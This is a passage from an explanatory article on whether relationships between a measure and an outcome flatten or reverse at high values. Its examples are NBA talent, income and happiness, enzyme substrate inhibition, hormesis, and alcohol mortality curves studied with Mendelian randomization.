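| Squared term | −1.49 (p = 0.014) | −1.13 (p < 0.001) |
| Share of top players at the quadratic's peak | 52% | 62% |
| Team-seasons beyond that peak | 27 | 13 |
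| Break between the two lines | 43% | 45% |
| Slope below the break | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Slope above the break | 0.09 (p = 0.743) | 0.31 (p = 0.013) |

The squared term was significant both times. Yet in the longer record, teams with more top players still won more, even above the break. An increase of ten percentage points in top players went with about three points more wins above the break and seven below it. Gula and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never falls, usually fitted better than the quadratic.

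The dispute showed that the squared term was not good evidence of a reversal, and that over most of the range in the NBA, extra talent brings smaller gains but not losses. It is still unclear what happens to a team made up almost entirely of stars. The highest share of stars in 64 seasons was 67%, and a slope averaged over everything above 45% could hide a downturn among the 13 team-seasons with the highest shares. Talent was also measured from the same games as the wins, so players on a team that happens to be having a good year look more talented. This pushes the slope upwards and could mask some harm.

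Long, Graf and Bilalic (2024) argue in *Never Too Much* that in football, too, more talent always leads to more success. The two-lines test does not reject every claimed reversal. Nelson and Simonsohn found a clearly negative second slope in a well-known study of competition and innovation, where innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Researchers are still examining that case, and *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) compares four kinds of regression on it.

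### What each mistake costs

The university can be wrong either by stopping at a score of 3.65, where the cubic peaks, because it fears a reversal, or by trusting the straight line and going further.

| Score selected | Average target if the relationship is constant | Average target if it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.65 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 6.40 | −3.84 |

If the relationship is constant, a university that stops early gives up a gain of 0.8 for every further standard deviation, and it may not notice because it never observes that gain. If the relationship reverses, continuing to 6 standard deviations loses three-quarters of the gain already made, and continuing to 8 leaves the university far worse off than if it had picked applicants at random.

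The gains from moving to higher scores grow linearly, but the losses from a reversal grow with the cube of the score. Going from 3.65 to 6 is worthwhile on average if the university puts the chance of a reversal below about 56%, while going to 8 is worthwhile only if it puts that chance below about 38%. Evidence that justifies a small step beyond the data may therefore not justify a large one.

A university that mistook gross errors for a reversal and rejected everyone with a score of 5 would lose the 23 in every 100 who are very able, even though a second exam would have identified most of them.

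If the university can observe the target along the way, it can limit both mistakes by raising the score half a standard deviation at a time and checking the results. Under the reversal, the target would be only 0.17 below its peak when the score reached 4.5. But research careers take years to judge, and only about one applicant in 300,000 scores that high.

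## Income and well-being: does the curve flatten?

People often use income as a proxy (M) for well-being (G), for example when they choose a job by its salary. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that above about $75,000 a year, higher income is no longer associated with better day-to-day feelings. Researchers have since disagreed about how to measure well-being and how to draw the curve relating it to income.

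### The plateau of 2010

Researchers distinguish emotional well-being, which is how people feel from day to day, from life evaluation, which is how they judge their lives. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, studied both using more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey from 2008 and 2009.

The interviewers asked yes/no questions about emotions, such as whether the person had felt sadness during a lot of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and smiling into "positive affect", and sadness and worry into "blue affect". For life evaluation, people placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

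The table compares neighbouring groups at the top of the income range. A t value above about 2 is significant.

| Annual household income | Positive affect | Blue affect | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000–120,000, compared with $60,000–90,000 | 0.8 percentage points higher (t = 4.4) | 1.3 points lower (t = 5.7) | 0.23 steps higher (t = 19.7) |
| Above $120,000, compared with $90,000–120,000 | 0.35 points higher (t = 1.9) | 0.1 points higher (t = 0.6) | 0.23 steps higher (t = 19.4) |

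Ladder scores kept rising with income, while emotional well-being hardly differed between the top two income groups. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that emotional well-being had stopped rising somewhere in the third-highest group, and $75,000 is the middle of that group's range. They concluded that "high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness".

### Asking people how they feel now

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults and averaged each person's reports.

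The averages followed a nearly straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of household income. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $20,000 to $40,000 is as long as the step from $100,000 to $200,000. Well-being rose by 0.109 standard deviations per unit of log income (a 2.7-fold increase in income) among people earning up to $80,000, and by 0.110 among people earning more. Life satisfaction also rose in a straight line.

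The sample did not represent the whole country. The median age was 33, only 36% were men, and everyone had a job. But the incomes closely matched the census distribution, and life satisfaction rose with income as it does in representative surveys. Killingsworth argues that only a very particular sampling bias could have produced so straight a line.

### How a yes/no question hides happiness

The earlier studies asked yes-or-no questions, so someone who answered yes could not report feeling any better. According to Killingsworth, over 70% of responses from even the poorest people in those studies were already at the highest level of positive feeling, rising to well over 80% at higher incomes. This ceiling can make a straight relationship appear to flatten. On his own scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the maximum.

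If happiness follows a normal distribution and people say yes when theirs exceeds a fixed level, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations for everyone adds 3.4 percentage points in a group where 70% already say yes. The same gain adds only 1.8 points where 89% say yes, which was the average for positive feelings at high incomes. This ceiling effect roughly halves the measured gain, so it can account for only part of the plateau.

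The yes/no questions also measured something narrower than happiness. When nearly everyone answers yes, the average rises only if some of the few who answer no switch to yes. So it mostly measures how many people are unhappy, and gives little information about how happy the others are.

### Fitting the curve for the less happy and the more happy

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together on Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three proposed that both results were right. If an unhappy minority stops gaining above some income, a survey that detects only unhappiness will find a plateau even though the average keeps rising.

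They tested this with quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates the average target at each proxy value, while quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile. For the 15th percentile, it fits a line with about 15% of people below it. This line minimizes a total penalty, which counts 0.85 for each point by which a person falls below the line and 0.15 for each point by which a person is above it.

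The researchers used the whole sample to fit each line. If they had instead fitted an ordinary line to only the unhappiest people, the selection alone would have flattened the slope, as it did when the university selected applicants by ability.

If the relationship is constant and the scatter is the same everywhere, the percentile lines are parallel. In the original exam, where average ability is 0.64M, the 15th percentile is 0.64M − 0.62 and the 85th is 0.64M + 0.62. The percentile lines for happiness were not parallel. The next table shows how many points each percentile rises on the 100-point scale when income doubles, calculated from the published slopes.

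| Percentile of happiness | Rise per doubling, up to $100,000 | Rise per doubling, above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 10th | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 15th | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 20th | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 25th | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 30th | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Up to the 15th percentile, the slopes above $100,000 did not differ significantly from zero, and at the 20th the slope was only marginally positive. At the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, the slope did not change significantly at $100,000. At the 85th it became steeper (p = 0.023). Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the kinds of misery that remain above $100,000, such as bereavement or clinical depression, but they did not test this.

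The average curve is straight partly because flattening among the least happy people and steepening among the happiest offset each other. The scatter around the curve still changes with income. Happiness varies less between people as income rises to $100,000, and more as income rises beyond that.

The percentiles compare different people at each income, so the flat line at the 15th percentile does not show that an unhappy person would gain nothing from a raise. The differences are also small. The 15th percentile was 0.3 points higher at $250,000 than at $100,000, and it would have been 1.7 points higher if the slope at lower incomes had continued. Even at the median, the difference between $15,000 and $250,000 was about five points out of 100. In the 2010 survey, the effect on well-being of a roughly fourfold difference in income was less than a third as large as the effect of a headache.

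### Three claims that people run together

The richest people are not the happiest, which follows from a weak correlation alone. In the phone data, the correlation between log income and average feeling is only 0.09. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, the richer of two random people is happier about 53% of the time. For life satisfaction, where the correlation is 0.17, the richer person is more satisfied about 55% of the time.

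In a sample of 33,391, the person with the highest income would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean in log income, but on average only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean in happiness. About 36% of people are happier than that. The happiest person would typically have a household income of about $115,000, not far above the median of $85,000. All of this can happen without the curve flattening, so an unhappy billionaire is not evidence of a plateau.

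Another claim is that each extra dollar brings less well-being than the one before. This follows from a straight line in log income. At a slope of 0.11, an extra $1,000 goes with about 0.0055 standard deviations more well-being for a household on $20,000 and about a tenth as much for a household on $200,000. But each doubling of income goes with the same gain, about 0.08 standard deviations. In Killingsworth's example, the difference in well-being between incomes of $20,000 and $60,000 should equal the difference between $60,000 and $180,000.

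When income is plotted in dollars, this line becomes a curve that rises steeply and then more and more slowly. The curve looks as if it levels off, but it keeps rising. Kahneman and Deaton warned that people had misread such plots as evidence that income makes no difference beyond some threshold. They preferred the logarithm of income because people generally notice percentage changes rather than absolute ones. A $100 raise means little to a financial executive and a lot to someone on the minimum wage, while a doubling of income may affect both similarly. So whether the relationship counts as constant depends on whether income is measured in dollars or on a logarithmic scale.

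Even without a plateau, the distribution of money matters a great deal. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, Killingsworth argues that policies that help the poorest could create far more total happiness than policies that raise the incomes of people who are already well off.

Finally, some people claim true saturation, meaning that beyond a certain income, more money does not increase well-being. Only a slope close to zero at high incomes can support this claim. The choice between dollars and log dollars does not matter here, because a flat line is flat on either scale.

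### What happens above $200,000

Both the 2021 and the 2023 papers fixed the threshold in advance, near the plateau reported in 2010. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Bennedsen (2024) instead estimated it from the same phone data. He fitted one line below each candidate threshold and another above it, then chose the threshold with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was about $200,000. Above that income, average well-being was flat, and so were the five percentiles he examined, from the 15th to the 85th.

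Bennedsen's two lines don't have to meet, and there is a gap between them at the $200,000 threshold. The lines imply that a household whose income rose from just below the threshold to just above it would suddenly become happier, then gain nothing from further income.

In *Connecting the dots*, Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026) required the lines to meet at the threshold, so the slope could change there but the level could not jump. Slopes are in standard deviations of well-being per unit of log income, and the last column is calculated from their standard errors.

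| Threshold | Slope below | Slope above | 95% interval for the slope above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| $200,000 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| $300,000 | 0.118 | 0.021 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| $500,000 | 0.117 | −0.276 | −0.71 to 0.16 |

With the lines joined, the plateau at $200,000 disappears. The best-fitting threshold is now $500,000, and the slope above it is negative but not significantly different from zero. The unjoined lines necessarily fit the data slightly better because they have more free parameters. Derlin and colleagues leave open whether happiness saturates. They conclude that the answer depends heavily on the assumed form of the curve, and they doubt that the true relationship has exactly one kink or jump.

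All four intervals include the slope found below the threshold, and from $300,000 upwards they also include zero. The phone data are therefore consistent both with a plateau above $300,000 and with no change at all, because so few people earn that much. Only 1.2% of the sample, or about 400 people, earned over $500,000, and Killingsworth pooled them into a single band with an assumed income of $625,000. If the line stayed straight, they should be about 0.05 standard deviations happier than the band below them, which is no more than the standard error of their average well-being. Searching for the best threshold adds to the uncertainty, because an ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher picked the threshold beforehand.

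Misreported incomes can also flatten the top of a curve, as gross errors did in the exam. Kahneman and Deaton removed about 3% of their observations because the stated income was implausible for the person's education, age and district. Such errors probably matter little in the phone data. If 33 of the 400 people in the top band had ordinary incomes and ticked the wrong box, the band's average would drop by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

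### Millionaires

To look far beyond incomes of $500,000, Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared his phone sample with two older surveys of wealthy people, which covered 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans and 2,129 millionaires. The wealthy were significantly happier than people who earned over $500,000. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, and the wealthiest groups close to 6.

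This does not mean that money starts to matter more at the top. If "low" is $15,000 and "middle" is $75,000, the middle income is five times the low one. On a straight line in log income, a well-being gap three times as large requires three more fivefold increases, which takes $75,000 to about $9.4 million a year. Some people on the Forbes list probably had incomes like that.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The wealthy were asked about their life satisfaction, not how they felt from moment to moment. Kahneman and Deaton also found no plateau in life evaluation, so the new data do not contradict their finding about feelings. Killingsworth thinks the result probably extends to feelings because the two kinds of well-being are closely related in his data, but he agrees that this needs testing. The groups also differ in ways besides wealth. The millionaires came from 17 countries, 70%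 were men, and their median age was between 45 and 54.

When the surveyed millionaires are compared with each other, their satisfaction differs little, with group averages between 5.79 and 5.97 out of 7. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) found that people worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those worth $8 million to $14.9 million were more satisfied by 0.15 standard deviations, and those worth $15 million or more by 0.10, a marginally significant difference. In a second survey, of 2,026 millionaires, only those worth more than $10 million were happier than the rest.

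People worth $15 million are at least five times as rich as those in the lowest group. If life satisfaction rose with log wealth as steeply as it rises with log income in the phone sample, they would be about 0.34 standard deviations more satisfied than that group, but the actual difference is 0.10. This looks like flattening, though a seven-point scale might produce the same result when the average is already close to 6. Wealth and income also measure different things, and more than a third of these millionaires reported a personal income below $50,000.

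### Do happiness scales only rank people?

All the slopes so far were calculated as if a step from 40 to 50 on a happiness scale were as large as a step from 80 to 90. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged this in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). They argue that survey answers show only the order of people's happiness, so researchers may stretch or squeeze parts of the scale if they keep the order. This can change which of two groups is happier on average. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that plausible changes of scale could reverse the standard results in each.

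Suppose everyone in a poorer group scores 60 for happiness, while in a richer group half the people score 40 and half score 82. The richer group has the higher average score, 61 against 60. Now suppose each extra point represents a smaller gain in happiness at higher scores, so that real happiness corresponds to the square root of the score. Average happiness is then 7.69 in the richer group and 7.75 in the poorer one, so the order reverses even though nobody's answer has changed.

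Stretching the scale can make the richer group's average lower only if that group does worse at some percentile. The slopes that Killingsworth and colleagues reported were all above zero, though some only barely, so the finding that richer people feel better on average is fairly robust. It is less secure above $500,000, where Derlin and colleagues found that the 15th percentile fell (p = 0.027), though this again rests on about 400 people.

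The shape of the curve depends much more than its direction on how the happiness scale is interpreted. Above $100,000, happiness levels off among the least happy and rises faster among the happiest. The curve therefore flattens if a point near the bottom of the scale represents a larger difference in feeling than a point near the top, and steepens if it represents a smaller one. The straight line in the phone data depends on treating every point on the scale as equal.

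This defence also assumes that rich and poor people use the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang tested that assumption for several kinds of groups and consistently rejected it.

### Would more money make the same person happier?

Kahneman and Deaton stress that their data concern differences between people, not what happens when someone's income changes. The same is true of the phone reports. Income can help pick out happy people even if it has no effect on happiness, but earning more can make someone happier only if income affects happiness.

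Killingsworth found factors that might connect income with happiness. People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the association between income and feelings, and trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38%, but these shares overlap and cannot be added. Feelings also improved with income more than four times as steeply among people who rated money as important as among those who did not.

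Higher incomes usually come with different jobs, and in a 2025 paper Killingsworth separated time at work from other time. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work*, happiness rose steadily with income outside work, but not at work. UNSW BusinessThink's *More money makes people happier, but not at work* describes the slope at work as flat to downward. Killingsworth suggests that longer hours, more responsibility and more stress cancel out the benefits of better pay. If so, the average curve combines a line that rises with one that doesn't, and someone who earns the same but works less might be on a steeper curve than either study of averages implies.

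Lotteries come closer to an experiment because chance decides who wins. Donnelly and colleagues summarize two early studies. In 1978, Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners, with average prizes of about $480,000, were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday activities. In 2007, Gardner and Oswald studied 137 winners with average prizes of about $200,000. These winners were under more mental stress in the year of the win but had slightly better psychological well-being two years later.

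Neither study was large enough to test the straight line. A prize of $200,000 spread over 20 years adds $10,000 a year. For a household on $85,000, the line predicts a gain of about 0.013 standard deviations, while the standard error for 137 people is about 0.085. Detecting such a gain reliably would take about 100,000 winners and as many non-winners, so finding no effect on happiness in a small group of winners is almost no evidence against the predicted gain.

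In a later study, *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had played. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference had not faded after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. This agrees with the finding from ordinary surveys that money is more closely related to how people judge their lives than to how they feel.

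In *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (2022), the psychologists Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn studied 200 people in seven countries who were given $10,000 each by two wealthy donors. Over the following months, the recipients were happier than 100 people who had received nothing. The gains were three times as large in the lower-income countries as in the higher-income ones, and they were detectable up to household incomes of about $123,000. A roughly logarithmic curve would produce this pattern, since $10,000 is 8% of a year's income at $123,000 and a much larger share for a poor household. The study supports a causal effect at ordinary incomes but cannot show what happens at $500,000, where the same gift is 2% of a year's income.

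### Which happiness?

What happens at the top also depends on which kind of well-being is measured. In 2018 the writer Scott Alexander illustrated this with surveys of countries. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from the worst possible to the best possible. Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. Australia does very well when the measure is a low rate of depression.

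Alexander argues that people learn the word "happiness" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. All the measures agree on cases like these, so two people can form slightly different ideas of happiness without noticing. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They may disagree about whether Costa Rica is happier than Finland, and more data on either country won't settle it, because they mean different things by "happiness".

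Kahneman and Deaton's comparison of the United States with about 150 countries shows the same split. The United States ranked ninth on the ladder and fifth for happiness, but 33rd for smiling, 69th for freedom from sadness and 89th for freedom from worry. It also had the fifth-highest level of stress. It could therefore look like one of the most successful countries in the world or a mediocre one, depending on the measure.

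In the phone data, life satisfaction and average feeling have a correlation of 0.61. If the two are jointly normal, people three standard deviations above the mean in life satisfaction would average only about 1.8 above it in how they feel. The most satisfied people are therefore unlikely to be the ones who feel best, even though the two measures agree well across the whole sample. In the 2010 survey, households that earned more than $120,000 rated their lives higher than those just below that income but felt no better, so a person choosing between two well-paid jobs would first need to decide whether to aim for a higher life rating or for feeling better.

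## Dose and response: real reversals and apparent ones

A chemist can set a dose exactly and a doctor can at least assign one, whereas nobody can randomly assign incomes to thousands of people for decades. Here the dose is the proxy (M) and the response is the target (G). Some dose-response curves certainly turn down at high doses, but for others researchers still disagree about whether the downturn is real.

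### An enzyme that its own raw material slows down

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction by holding a molecule, its substrate, in a pocket called the active site and turning it into a product. When substrate is scarce, most active sites are empty, so adding substrate speeds up the reaction. In ordinary saturation, the rate then levels off towards a maximum, Vmax, as the sites fill.

Some enzymes also slow down when there is too much substrate. In the simplest model, which *Assessment of Enzyme Inhibition* sets out, a second substrate molecule attaches to an enzyme that already holds one and blocks it:

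rate = Vmax × S / (Km + S + S²/Ki)

S is the substrate concentration. Km is the concentration that would give half the maximum rate if there were no blocking. Ki is the concentration at which half of the enzymes that hold at least one substrate molecule also hold a second. The three terms in the denominator are proportional to the amounts of empty, working and blocked enzyme. The table uses Km = 1 and Ki = 100.

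| Substrate (S) | Rate without blocking (share of Vmax) | Rate with blocking (share of Vmax) | Share of enzyme blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.498 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 91% |

The number of working enzymes grows in proportion to S at first, but the number of blocked ones grows with S². Blocking eventually lowers the rate, which peaks at S = √(Km × Ki), or 10 here. Up to S = 1 the two curves differ by at most half a percent, so a chemist who measured only that range would see ordinary saturation and overestimate the rate at S = 1,000 elevenfold.

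*Analysis of the substrate inhibition of complete and partial types* describes such behaviour as extremely widespread among enzymes. In the complete type the rate falls towards zero, as in the table, while in the partial type it falls to a plateau because an enzyme holding two molecules still works a little. A well-known example is acetylcholinesterase, which breaks down a chemical that carries signals between nerves.

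A measured reversal need not fit the formula. In *The Lysozyme Inhibitor Thionine Acetate Is Also an Inhibitor*, the bacterial enzyme Slt35 worked fastest at 0.4 mg of substrate per millilitre and much more slowly above that, while a related enzyme, lysozyme, showed no decline over the range tested. The researchers could not fit the Slt35 data well, and the constants they obtained would put the peak at about 0.1 mg per millilitre. The evidence for the downturn therefore comes from the measurements, and the formula only suggests why it happens.

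Even in a test tube, a downturn can be false. *Assessment of Enzyme Inhibition* warns that adding a lot of substrate can change the acidity or saltiness of the mixture. The substrate may also contain an impurity that inhibits the enzyme, as happened with some supplies of a chemical called benzylamine. The amount of impurity rises with the dose, so the curve turns down even though the substrate itself does no harm. A chemist can purify the substrate and try again, but in medicine it is much harder to separate a dose from whatever comes with it.

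### Can a little poison be good for you?

Hormesis is a reversal in which a low dose of a harmful agent stimulates an organism and a higher dose damages it. Chester Southam and John Ehrlich coined the word in 1943, after they found that red cedar extract killed fungi at high concentrations but made them grow faster at low ones. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has since argued that this pattern is the normal shape of a dose-response curve. His usual explanation is that mild damage sets off repairs that overshoot. The gain is modest, typically peaking at 30% to 60% above untreated controls.

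In a 2001 paper on how often U-shaped responses occur, Calabrese and Linda Baldwin searched 20,285 toxicology articles. Only 195 had suitable data, mainly because toxicologists seldom test many doses below the level that causes harm. These articles contained 668 dose-response relationships, of which 245 (37%) met the criteria for hormesis.

That share is hard to interpret because chance alone can produce what looks like hormesis. Suppose a chemical has no effect at four low doses, and an experimenter compares each dose with one untreated group of the same size. All five groups are equally likely to have the lowest average, so in about one experiment in five the untreated group will have it and every low dose will seem to help. Calabrese and Baldwin also weighed statistical significance and effect size, so this cannot explain all their cases, but a stimulated group is weak evidence until someone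 repeats the experiment.

A second objection, made by Kristina Thayer and colleagues in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (2005), is that a low dose may help by one measure and harm by another. In rats, dioxin reduced breast tumours but increased liver tumours. People also differ in sensitivity, so a dose that stimulates one person may injure another.

Regulators have mostly agreed with the critics. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected three petitions to base radiation limits on hormesis instead of the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. Hormesis clearly occurs in some organisms for some effects, but this doesn't show that a low dose of a given poison improves a person's overall health, which usually hasn't been tested.

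### Chemicals that act like hormones

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones, such as bisphenol A (BPA), a component of some plastics. In their 2012 review, *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues collected many examples of non-monotonic curves, meaning curves that change direction. They concluded that researchers cannot predict the effects of these chemicals at low doses from their effects at high doses.

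There are several reasons to expect the response to a hormone to reverse as the dose rises. Hormones act by binding to receptors, and a cell may make fewer receptors when there is too much hormone. A chemical may also trigger growth through one receptor at low doses and poison the cell at high ones. Suppose the growth effect of a dose D is 10D/(1 + D) and the poisoning effect is 10D/(100 + D). Each effect rises steadily with dose and levels off, but growth minus poisoning is 0.9 at a dose of 0.1, 8.2 at 10 and 0.9 again at 1,000.

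Toxicologists usually set safety limits by finding a dose with no visible effect in animals and dividing it by a safety factor, often 100. If the lowest dose they test is 1,000, and an effect of 0.9 is too small to notice, they will declare a dose of 10 safe, even though the effect peaks there.

Lorenz Rhomberg and Julie Goodman replied in 2012 that the review had gathered positive examples without weighing them against studies that found nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepted in a 2013 draft that non-monotonic curves exist, but considered them uncommon in whole animals and unlikely to make its tests miss a harmful chemical. A National Research Council panel then criticized the agency for not evaluating the studies consistently. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority's scientific committee confirmed non-monotonic curves in certain studies, particularly for effects that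 work through receptors, and proposed a procedure for judging them.

CLARITY-BPA, a large American government study of BPA in rats, shows why the dispute persists. In one part of the study, reported in 2018, breast tumours were significantly more common than in untreated rats at the lowest of five doses, but not at the four higher ones. People who expect harm to grow with dose will attribute this to chance, since a large study makes many comparisons, while those who expect hormone-like curves will see the low-dose effect they predicted. Only a repeat with several doses near the lowest one could decide between these explanations.

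### Alcohol: how quitters can bend a curve

Heavy drinking shortens lives, but the effect of light drinking is disputed. Many studies have found that people who drink a little die at a lower rate than people who drink nothing. In these studies, the risk of death falls and then rises as alcohol intake increases, forming a J-shaped curve. A 2006 analysis of 34 studies found the lowest risk at one or two drinks a day, about 20% below that of abstainers.

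In nearly all these studies people chose how much to drink, and many non-drinkers had stopped because they were ill. *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) combined 107 studies with more than 4.8 million participants. In 86 of the studies, the "abstainers" included former drinkers, occasional drinkers or both. Former drinkers had a 26% higher risk of death than lifetime abstainers.

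A made-up case shows how counting former drinkers as abstainers can produce a J-shaped curve. Suppose that light drinking has no effect on mortality, and that moderate, high and very high intakes raise it by 5%, 19% and 35%. If half the comparison group are former drinkers whose risk is 26% higher than that of lifetime abstainers, the group's average risk is 13% higher. Dividing each drinking group's risk by 1.13 gives relative risks of 0.88, 0.93, 1.05 and 1.19. Light drinkers now appear to have a 12% lower risk than abstainers, even though the true risk never falls as intake rises.

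Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and for other differences between the studies, such as age, sex and whether researchers had controlled for smoking.

| Alcohol per day | Relative risk of death, unadjusted | Relative risk of death, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.3 g | 0.92 | 0.96 (0.86 to 1.06) |
| 1.3 to under 25 g | 0.85 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) |
| 25 to under 45 g | 1.02 | 1.05 (0.96 to 1.14) |
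| 45 to under 65 g | 1.07 | 1.19 (1.07 to 1.32) |
| 65 g or more | 1.35 | 1.35 (1.23 to 1.47) |

An American standard drink contains 14 g of alcohol. After adjustment, the dip in risk for light drinkers shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant, though the confidence interval still includes a 15% reduction. Light drinkers had a relative risk of 0.97 compared with occasional drinkers, who have less than one drink a week. The adjustments may not go far enough, because they compare whole studies and because in some surveys most people who say they have never drunk are former drinkers.

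Besides quitters, differences in lifestyle can distort comparisons between drinkers and abstainers. In *Association of Habitual Alcohol Intake With Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, Biddinger, Emdin and colleagues (2022) found that light and moderate drinkers in the UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers, smoked less than abstainers, weighed less, exercised more and ate more vegetables. Moderate drinkers had significantly lower rates of high blood pressure and coronary artery disease, but the differences stopped being significant once the researchers adjusted for six such factors.

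### Letting genes assign the drinks

Some people inherit gene variants that make them drink a little more or less. Conception assigns these variants roughly at random, much as a trial assigns patients to treatments, so researchers can compare the health of people with different variants without having to account for why each person drinks. This method, called Mendelian randomization, goes wrong if a variant affects health by some route other than alcohol, which geneticists call pleiotropy.

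Among 371,463 people, Biddinger and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in genetically predicted drinking raised the odds of coronary artery disease by 38% and of high blood pressure by 28%. To check whether the genetic variants affected disease by routes other than drinking (pleiotropy), they looked at lifelong abstainers and found no link between the variants and disease.

These figures are average slopes, so they cannot rule out a dip, because a straight line through a J-shaped curve also slopes upwards. To find the shape, Biddinger and colleagues subtracted the part of each person's drinking that their genes predicted, grouped people by the remainder, and estimated the genetic effect in each group. Risk rose at every level of drinking, slightly up to seven drinks a week and several-fold from 21. With a second set of variants, risk did not rise until about 7 to 14 drinks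 a week, and the risk of high blood pressure dipped slightly, which the team attributed to pleiotropy.

Their method assumes that the variants change everyone's drinking by the same amount. Burgess (2023) warned in *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates* that this may be false. Suppose a variant adds half a drink a day among light drinkers and two among heavy drinkers, and every drink does equal harm. The variant will then cause four times as much extra illness among heavy drinkers as among light ones. A researcher who assumes that it adds one drink a day for everyone will conclude that each drink does four times as much harm to heavy drinkers.

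Kassaw, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alcohol consumption and the risk of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, found that the assumption was strongly violated for alcohol. They applied a newer method, which ranks people first by their genes and then by their drinking, to 278,093 people in the same database. The ordinary analysis gave a J-shaped curve, but the genetic analysis gave a straight line, with 27% higher odds of death for each extra 8 g of alcohol a day.

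That slope is suspiciously steep. Compounded over 65 g a day, it implies about seven times the odds of death, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that drinkers at that level had a risk only 35% higher. Kassaw and colleagues acknowledge that their genetic score was also associated with smoking and poverty, though adjusting for these made little difference. Genes may also reflect a lifetime of drinking, including binges, better than a single questionnaire does.

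The newer method can also produce a curve where none exists. Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, simulated 100,000 people in whom the exposure had no effect on the outcome. They let an unmeasured factor alter how strongly the genes acted, and let a confounder influence both exposure and outcome. Both methods then gave estimates of opposite sign at low and high exposure. In one version the exposure seemed to help at low levels and harm at high ones, a false J-curve, although the estimate for the whole sample was consistent with zero.

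Burgess (2024), in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations*, explains that dividing people by their exposure can undo the random assignment of genes. For example, heavy drinkers with genes for light drinking must have another strong reason to drink, such as stress. Among heavy drinkers, these genes are therefore associated with stress, so comparing people by their genes is no longer fair. Another paper, *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, tested both methods on outcomes that the exposures could not have affected, and found bias for body weight, vitamin D and LDL cholesterol.

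The genetic studies are therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about the shape of the curve. They suggest that drinking more is harmful on average and give little support to a benefit, but they cannot rule out a small dip in risk below one drink a day. The evidence on direction is also mixed. In a review of such studies, *Alcohol consumption in relation to cardiovascular diseases and mortality*, six of the nine that examined cardiovascular disease found no association.

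### The latest reviews of alcohol

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the matter. The US National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) combined eight recent studies and found that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk of death than people who had never drunk. The committee had moderate certainty in this association. Excluding former drinkers removes the simplest objection, but all eight studies raised some concerns about bias, and most examined intakes of only about 0.7 drinks a day. Among moderate drinkers, those who drank more had about the same risk as those who drank less.

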